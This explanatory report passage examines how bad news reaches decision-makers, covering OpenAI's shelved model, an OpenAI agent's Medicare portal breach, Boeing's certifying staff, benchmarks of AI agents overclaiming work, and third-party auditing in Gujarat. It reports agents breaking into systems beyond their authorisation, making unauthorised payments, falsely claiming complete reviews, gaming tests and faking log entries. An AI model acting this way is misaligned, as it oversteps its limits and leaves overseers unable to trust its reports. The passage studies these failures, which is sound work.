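Developers can also warn of a danger they haven't established. OpenAI once announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its framework. This approach treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, which is sensible when deciding on safeguards. But the announcement is weak evidence of what the model can do, since a developer that had tested very little could say the same. OpenAI later ran the tests described earlier and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

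Neither accusation easily explains what happened to OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

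If OpenAI had been determined to call its models safe, it could have released this one with a favourable summary. These faults are also an unlikely way to advertise a model's power, because a customer who might want a model that is dangerously good at hacking has no use for one that deceives its owner. OpenAI gave up a product launch by withholding the model, which makes the decision more believable than a statement would be.

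Still, this is one decision, and OpenAI made it when the Hugging Face incident had already drawn attention to its safety practices. The company may also have lost little by it, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Outsiders can't tell how many other models had troubling results and went on sale anyway. In this case, at least, the employees who ran the tests got their bad news to someone able and willing to stop the release.

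## How bad news travels inside AI companies

Before OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, somebody had to tell its leaders that the model had done badly in tests. News like this often passes through several people, each of whom may have a reason to soften or withhold it.

Suppose a researcher finds, ten days before a launch, that the new model switched off its own logging in 12 of 400 test runs. A delay would upset hundreds of colleagues who have finished their work on time, so she is tempted to repeat the test and hope the first result was a fluke. She reports the 12 runs but leaves out three others that she isn't sure how to interpret. Her team leader worries about the team's reputation, because executives may ask why nobody found the fault earlier. His summary gives the 3% rate but doesn't mention that the testers had time to try only one kind of task.

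The head of safety takes the summary to the chief executive. Both own shares that could lose value if the launch is delayed. She says the problem is rare and engineers have a fix, but doesn't mention that the fix is untested. The chief executive, who is loyal to the people who built the model, then tells the board that testing found some minor issues and the launch is on schedule. Nobody has stated a false number, but the directors might have delayed the launch if they had read the researcher's notes.

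By now four people have summarised the result. If the notes contained ten caveats and each person dropped one in five, the number left after n summaries would be

10 × 0.8ⁿ.

Suppose a report with 10 caveats passes through four stages of summary on its way to the board, and each stage drops 20% of the remaining caveats at random. On average, 8 caveats remain after the first stage, 6.4 after the second, 5.1 after the third and 4.1 after the fourth. Any particular caveat, including one that would have stopped the launch, has a 41% chance of reaching the board.

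People are more likely to drop unwelcome caveats than harmless ones, though. Suppose five of the ten caveats are unwelcome, and each person drops 35% of those but only 5% of the harmless ones. The first person still drops two of the ten on average. After four summaries, the board receives about five caveats, more than if people dropped them at random. That makes the report look candid, but only about one of the remaining caveats is unwelcome.

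News can also arrive too late. If each of the four spends three days checking the facts before passing them on, the board hears about the problem two days after the launch.

A company can reduce these losses by removing levels of reporting. Cutting the number of summaries from four to two raises a caveat's chance of reaching the board from 41% to 64%. Keeping all four and adding a second route with four summaries would raise it to 65%, but only if the two routes are independent. They aren't independent if both pass through the same chief executive, who can drop the caveat from both.

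### Boeing's certifying employees

Boeing has measured the pressure on employees who do a similar job. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. For large aircraft, this delegated work routinely exceeds 90% of the total, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA.

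In November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who checked compliance on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and more than 520 replied. Of them, 39%, or about 200 people, believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role. The results appear in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote using Boeing's presentation of the survey.

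The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that 29% of respondents were "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure", according to an article reposted on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*. More than 80% were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with such pressure. The two shares add up to more than 109%, so at least 9% of respondents were confident that Boeing had these procedures but still worried about the consequences of reporting pressure.

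At a 2019 hearing, a member of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey's 39% figure. He didn't answer the question, replying instead that 97% of the employees understood the process for reporting undue pressure. The survey covered several airliners, not just the MAX. Bloomberg reports that Congress got it from an individual, not from Boeing's formal handover of documents.

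Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing engineers had asked in June 2016 whether pilots would struggle with repeated activations, but their colleagues largely dismissed the concerns or didn't address them properly. The committee concluded that the project's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The FAA did not get a full picture of how the software worked until January 2019, three months after the first crash.

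Information can also reach a company's leaders intact and still change nothing. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production because he was worried about exhausted workers and rising numbers of defects. After retiring he wrote to Muilenburg, then to Boeing's general counsel, and on February 19, 2019, to every member of the board. The directors never replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks after he wrote to them. His case shows how Boeing treated warnings, though the committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash.

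Later surveys suggest the pressure has eased. Aviation Week reports that the share of Boeing's certifying employees who perceived interference fell from 40.1% in 2019 to 13.9% in 2022, and the share worried about retaliation fell from 37.1% to 24.1%. An outside firm ran the 2022 survey and the FAA helped with the questions, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. In the meantime, Congress had changed the law, and the FAA gave each of these employees a named contact at the agency, so they could reach the regulator without going through Boeing's managers.

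Staff who test AI models don't certify them on a government's behalf, so Boeing's percentages may not apply to them. They may find it easier to change employers, but those who own shares also have more to lose from a delay. Boeing's experience is most useful as a warning about written procedures, since its employees knew theirs well and many were still afraid. That warning applies to policies such as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which requires managers to escalate concerns promptly and promises to protect staff from retaliation.

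### What OpenAI's directors were told

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Staff protested and he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, described her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund. She also said that he several times gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked.

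OpenAI replied with a statement based on comments by Bret Taylor, who chaired its new board. IT Pro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports that the company pointed to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the dismissal, which concluded that concerns about product safety were not the basis for the old board's decision. This finding concerns the directors' motives, so it does not rule out that Altman misinformed them about safety processes. They could have dismissed him because they no longer trusted him, without believing that any product was dangerous.

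Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company went to trial in May 2026, and the evidence included a sworn video deposition from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Sam Altman had said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports the verdict, but the case was about OpenAI's corporate structure, so the verdict didn't settle whether Murati's account was correct.

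| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The board said it dismissed Altman for a lack of candour | The board's own statement | Established |
| Altman misinformed directors about safety processes | Toner's account | Disputed |
| The dismissal was not about product safety | The law firm's review, as OpenAI describes it | Compatible with Toner's account |
| Altman falsely told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati's sworn testimony | Sworn, but not settled by the verdict |

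All of these people have interests in the dispute. Toner has a decision to defend, Taylor speaks for the company, and Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Murati's statement carries somewhat more weight because lying under oath is a crime. It also concerns a claim she could have checked with the lawyers. Outside directors would have found it much harder to check a description of the company's safety processes, since they depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew.

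### Eighty-three days

The 2026 incidents are better evidence of how quickly bad news travels, because many of the dates are public. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, mostly from documents that a minister released to parliament.

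| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
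| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |

Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for up to 54 days. The company found it only after the Hugging Face incident in July, when it went back through billions of test and training runs. Better monitoring, but not more candour, could have shortened this period.

For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the vulnerability without telling the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. His explanation is plausible, since the researcher in the earlier example also wanted to check again. But the vulnerability remained open while OpenAI investigated, and someone else could have used it.

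OpenAI then sent the news to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes a five-paragraph email signed "Best". The government also moved slowly, taking nine more days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026), Kobie reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI took.

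Altman also met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, that September. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it weeks earlier. The public timeline doesn't show whether the company's internal reporting failed to get the news to Altman or he knew and was not candid with Marles.

OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Although OpenAI was slow to notify the government, the government learned of the breach only through that notice. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

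### Nineteen published cases

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, on June 26, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

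Sometimes the first to review an AI agent's work was another AI model. One agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the break-in as a problem. If researchers see only what a grader flags, they can miss incidents like this.

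The cases are evidence of both a failure to detect problems and a working channel for reporting them. OpenAI's monitoring missed serious misbehaviour for months, and the company began its large review only after an incident it could not keep private. Once the review found cases, however, employees got embarrassing details published, including some that would have been easy to leave out, such as models trying to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data during training. The news had also reached people who could slow the company down. In an August interview quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and gave this as part of his explanation for pausing Astra's training.

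The number of published cases doesn't show how well a company's models behave. Suppose two developers' models each misbehave 40 times. One developer checks nearly all its records, finds 38 cases and publishes half of them. The other checks a tenth of its records, finds 4 and publishes them all. The first has more public cases, 19 to 4, because it looked harder, even though it was less candid about what it found. A reader who knows only the two totals would probably trust the second developer more, in the mistaken belief that its models behave better.

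OpenAI appears to be searching hard for further incidents. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations. Outsiders can't tell how many of the cases OpenAI will publish, but they can measure delays. The time from an incident to its discovery indicates how good the monitoring is, and the time from discovery to notification indicates how quickly the company passes on bad news.

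In September OpenAI set deadlines for publicly disclosing safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new process, which lets any employee flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, though the company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. The Medicare breach would probably have gone on the slower track, so the new deadlines might not have prevented the delay that caused the most anger.

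Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if their reviewers disagree, which lets them bypass a cautious middle manager. But senior leaders also have launches and a share price to protect, much as Soviet provincial secretaries depended on the results of the factories they supervised. An appeal to the board or an outside body would be more independent.

Staff may also hesitate to use an internal channel. AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers in AI, suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone can't establish a higher risk, because most people probably report problems to their employer first. If 95% of whistleblowers did so, and faced the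 same risk as those who went to a regulator, they would make up about 95% of the cases. Whether or not internal reporting is riskier, the protection promised in a company policy depends on the law and on the managers who enforce it.

### A record made mostly of failures

Much less is public about how bad news travels at other developers. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Like a clean test result, this is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. Anthropic and OpenAI both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

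Most of the detailed evidence about OpenAI emerged through a boardroom dispute, a lawsuit and a series of break-ins, so it over-represents cases where internal warnings failed. A tester whose warning reaches the right executive in time usually has no reason to tell a journalist, and the company may fix the model and release it a month later. The public record can therefore show that bad news sometimes fails to reach the people who need it, but it can't show how often this happens.

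Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, read governance records, and give boards their full, unredacted findings. Directors could then compare an auditor's account with the chief executive's. A developer could also ask its testers, in an anonymous survey, whether they had felt undue pressure and whether they feared the consequences of reporting it, two questions that Boeing asked in 2016.

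## AI systems that overstate their own work

The researcher who found the logging fault had seen it herself, and the news weakened only as other people summarised it. Today she might be summarising a report from an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. Agents write much of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. Suppose she asks one to read 400 test transcripts and count those in which the new model switched off its logging. The agent opens 250 of them, then writes that it reviewed all 400 and found 7 cases. She and her team leader pass on that result, and the board receives an inflated safety claim even though every person in the chain was honest.

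### Files the agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents overstate their work. Its test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a collection of 100 to 519 files and asks for a short brief. In three of the five scenarios, the agent reviews software, for example to decide if a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, it checks mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next few weeks of work. Every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents to cheat and asked them to report how they had scoped their review.

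A program first searches the log of the agent's actions for lines of text that occur in only one file. A file counts as opened if the agent saw just one of its unique lines. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares the agent's report with the list of unopened files and decides whether the agent admitted skipping them, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

The researchers tested each of 12 models 20 times per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software reviews. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the user would not have learned of the gap from the report. At most 47% of the claims of a complete review were true (366 of 775), assuming that every agent that opened all its files made that claim.

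Some models misled users mostly by omission, others by making false claims. When Grok-4.6 left files unopened, it made a false claim only 10% of the time but failed to mention the unopened files 66% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never misled users by omission, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of such runs. That was still the lowest misleading rate of the 12 models, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete work.

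The researchers had also planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

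Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that opened everything. Some of that difference may come from the mix of scenarios, since both the defects and the agents' behaviour varied between scenarios. But reading clearly mattered, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others.

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where defects were hardest to spot. But their users knew that someone had to look again. A manager who ranked agents only by the defects they found would rank these candid agents last.

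These percentages are for long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying their rates to other tasks. They also developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The test does not rule out that models knew they were being evaluated, but knowing this would probably have made them report more carefully, so the true rates would be higher.

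Studies of ordinary use find fewer serious cases. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. This is compatible with OverclaimBench's figure, which counts any undisclosed gap in a demanding review. If the 2% rate held at a company whose staff ran 10,000 sessions a day, the company would still get about 200 severely misleading reports daily.

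### Dividing the work among more agents

An agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, which adds another level of reporting. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". To test the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran six models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

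| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents improved the work but made agents less candid about the reviews they still left incomplete. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete, but the number of agents that admitted a gap fell by a much larger proportion, from 66 to 12. A manager who uses subagents will therefore be misled less often overall, but has less reason to be reassured by a report without a warning.

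### Passing the tests and failing the task

Programmers usually check an agent's code by running tests, which seem harder to fool than a human reader. *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not those that combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to test cases.

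*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents asked to build a library, a reusable set of functions for other programs. When the agents could check their work against the tests, they built a throwaway demonstration that passed them, while the library itself was missing or did nothing. Without that feedback, they built too little of the library. The Texarkana contractors raised their scores in much the same way when they taught children the answers to the final test.

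Agents also often write their own tests and stop when those pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A manager who hears that "all tests pass" therefore learns almost nothing if the agent wrote the tests. The pass rate on hidden tests dropped to 24.5% after a failed stage.

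Other errors occur at the end of a job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it classified in agents' reports overstated success, most often by calling unfinished work complete. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading the result to the wrong copy of the project. The person waiting for the work did not receive it.

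### Cheating rates from one laboratory

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the broadest recent comparison of cheating by AI models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

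| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In this test, cheating means deceiving the scoring system, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The test therefore measures how agents work more than how they describe it, but an agent that cheats and hands over the result as if it hadn't has misled its user.

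The margins of error are wide. Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little. But the margins of error can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the tasks private, so outsiders can't check what counted as cheating in each case. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the developer whose models did best. OpenAI mentioned his work for Gray Swan when he joined its board in 2024. There is no evidence that this connection affected the results, and Anthropic's models also did well. Still, a second laboratory should repeat the test before a buyer relies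 on the ranking.

### Rewards for looking finished

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design these tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended solutions that earn high scores.

Suppose a grader reads only the final report. It gives 1 point for a report of finished work and a smaller score, a, for an honest admission that the work is incomplete. With probability p it also checks the log, and a false claim it catches earns −f. When the agent hasn't finished, a false claim earns (1 − p) − pf on average, so honesty earns more only if

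p > (1 − a)/(1 + f).

Suppose an AI system earns 1 point for a false claim of success that goes undetected, nothing for one that is caught, and 0.3 for admitting failure. The grader then has to check more than 70% of reports for admitting failure to score higher on average. Deducting 1 point for each false claim caught halves that threshold to 35%. Raising the score for admitting failure to 0.6, with no penalty, lowers it from 70% to 40%. When the grader checks too few reports, training rewards false ones, as the Soviet state did when it paid bonuses for output that didn't exist.

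The most direct evidence that this happens in practice comes from OpenAI's o3 model. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. When OpenAI later trained GPT-5, it included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't complete them. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, so the remedy either didn't carry over to this kind of task or wasn't strong enough.

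Smyth and colleagues did not test what caused the behaviour they measured, and they offer a second explanation. If the model finished every training task because the tasks were easy, the rules "do the work" and "say that the work is done" would always have earned the same score. The model could have learned either rule, and the difference would appear only on a longer job. In that case no grader ever rewarded a false report, and the remedy would be to include training tasks that the model can't finish.

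The comparison with a Soviet factory director is useful for designing rewards but misleading about deterrence. A director who expects an inspection next month may report honestly this month. A deployed model receives no bonuses or fines, so catching it in a false claim changes its behavior only if the developer uses the result in further training.

### Does the agent know?

Smyth and colleagues ask only whether a claim contradicts the agent's own log, which avoids the question of intent. Inflation, as defined here, doesn't require intent either, because it includes claims that the reporter could easily have found to be false, such as an agent's wrong count of the files it has opened.

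Some false reports look more like carelessness than deceit. In the proof-review scenario, a model received a single file containing a proof with one faulty step. When the model approved the file, it restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, as if it were recalling the familiar proof instead of reading the one supplied. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Similarly, the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place may have had no record showing the mistake.

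Other cases are harder to excuse. Transluce found agents that acknowledged in their written reasoning that they shouldn't do something, then quietly did it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. However, written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, but says that this does not imply a human-like intention to deceive. A manager reading the report still has to decide whether to believe it, and a careless false claim does as much harm as a deliberate one.

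### Newer models and complete logs

Developers can point to newer models that cheat less, but progress hasn't been steady everywhere. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. OverclaimBench did not include Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models, which may also report more honestly. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of AISI's hacking tests, reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

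The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Companies give better models harder tasks and more of them. If a company replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and gave the new model four times as many tasks, the company would have slightly more cases of cheating than before, even if the rates on Gray Swan's test held for the company's own work.

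A stronger reply is that agents leave complete records. Fan and colleagues had to use grain shipments to infer what Chinese officials knew in 1959. An agent's log can list every command it ran and every line it received, so a program can show within seconds that the agent never opened a particular file. A company could automatically attach that list to each report, and the researcher with 400 transcripts would see at once that 150 were missing from it.

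Other claims are harder to check this way. The log shows which lines reached the agent, but not whether the agent took them into account. OverclaimBench's agents failed to report about 17% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read. Whether a program is secure or an experiment is well designed is also a matter of judgement. NIST used a transcript-review tool to look for cheating and had people confirm each case the tool reported, but warns that it may have missed others. Agents also produce far more material than people can read. Companies can have other AI models read the logs, but then they need a way to check those models' reports too.

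An agent's logs can be false. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A developer can therefore treat a log as independent evidence only if the agent cannot alter it and software outside the agent's control keeps it.

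## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Secure logs help a developer check its agents, but outsiders still need someone to check the developer's reports. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against evidence, including evidence that isn't public. Auditors can also have reasons to inflate their reports. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who delivers bad news may lose a client.

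Suppose an audit firm expects $120,000 in future profit from a client if it reports that all is well. If it reports a violation it expects nothing, because the client will hire someone else. A regulator that catches the firm in a false report will take away its licence, which is worth $1 million. If V is the future profit, L is the value of the licence and p is the chance of getting caught, a false report pays whenever

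V > pL.

The regulator would have to catch 12% of false reports to keep this firm honest. It could also make the licence more valuable, which raises L, or take the choice of auditor away from the client, which reduces V.

### An experiment with 473 factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the most polluting plants to submit annual audits. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An auditing firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking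 the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 with the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
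- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are unannounced repeat measurements of a random sample of an auditor's results. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

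Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which the auditors of those plants did not expect. The table compares the auditors' readings for airborne particles with the colleges' readings. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Readings for airborne particles | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
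| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

The reports clustered below the limit, as the earlier model of thresholds predicts. The back-checks did not cluster there, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply.

Across all pollutants under the old system, auditors reported that about 84% of readings were within the limits, but the back-checks found that only 56% were. The difference, 29% of readings, was false compliance. The new system reduced it by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when they worked under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

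About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For one measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and most of them still exceeded the limits. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

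### Which part worked?

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every plant under the new system got all the reforms together. Testing them separately would have required more groups, and 473 plants were too few to divide further.

The bonus for accuracy may have made auditors report more accurately. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but did not jump at the other plants. However, the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised that another might follow.

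Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe one, which makes V positive again, so random assignment needs back-checks. If plants choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency will keep winning business even if back-checks sometimes catch it. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to invent them, however it was matched with the plant.

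Gujarat nevertheless adopted only some of the reforms. The regulator's leaders approved them in 2012, but getting the court's permission took three years. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later the regulator still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks, and its staff were reading the audit reports instead. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Nobody tested this combination of reforms, and it lacks the back-checks that would show whether it works.

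Two other Indian states studied Gujarat's reforms and kept their old rules. The national government introduced environmental auditors in 2025, partly because nearly half of the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant. Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes random allocation of audits, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants can also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance. The rules forbid an auditor from having other financial ties to a plant but leave fees to later guidelines, although Gujarat's experience had shown how much fees matter.

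### Credit ratings, Enron and car inspections

Better-paid professionals face the same pressure. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that measured the effect. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that charged borrowers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed most when the agency that charged borrowers probably had more business at stake.

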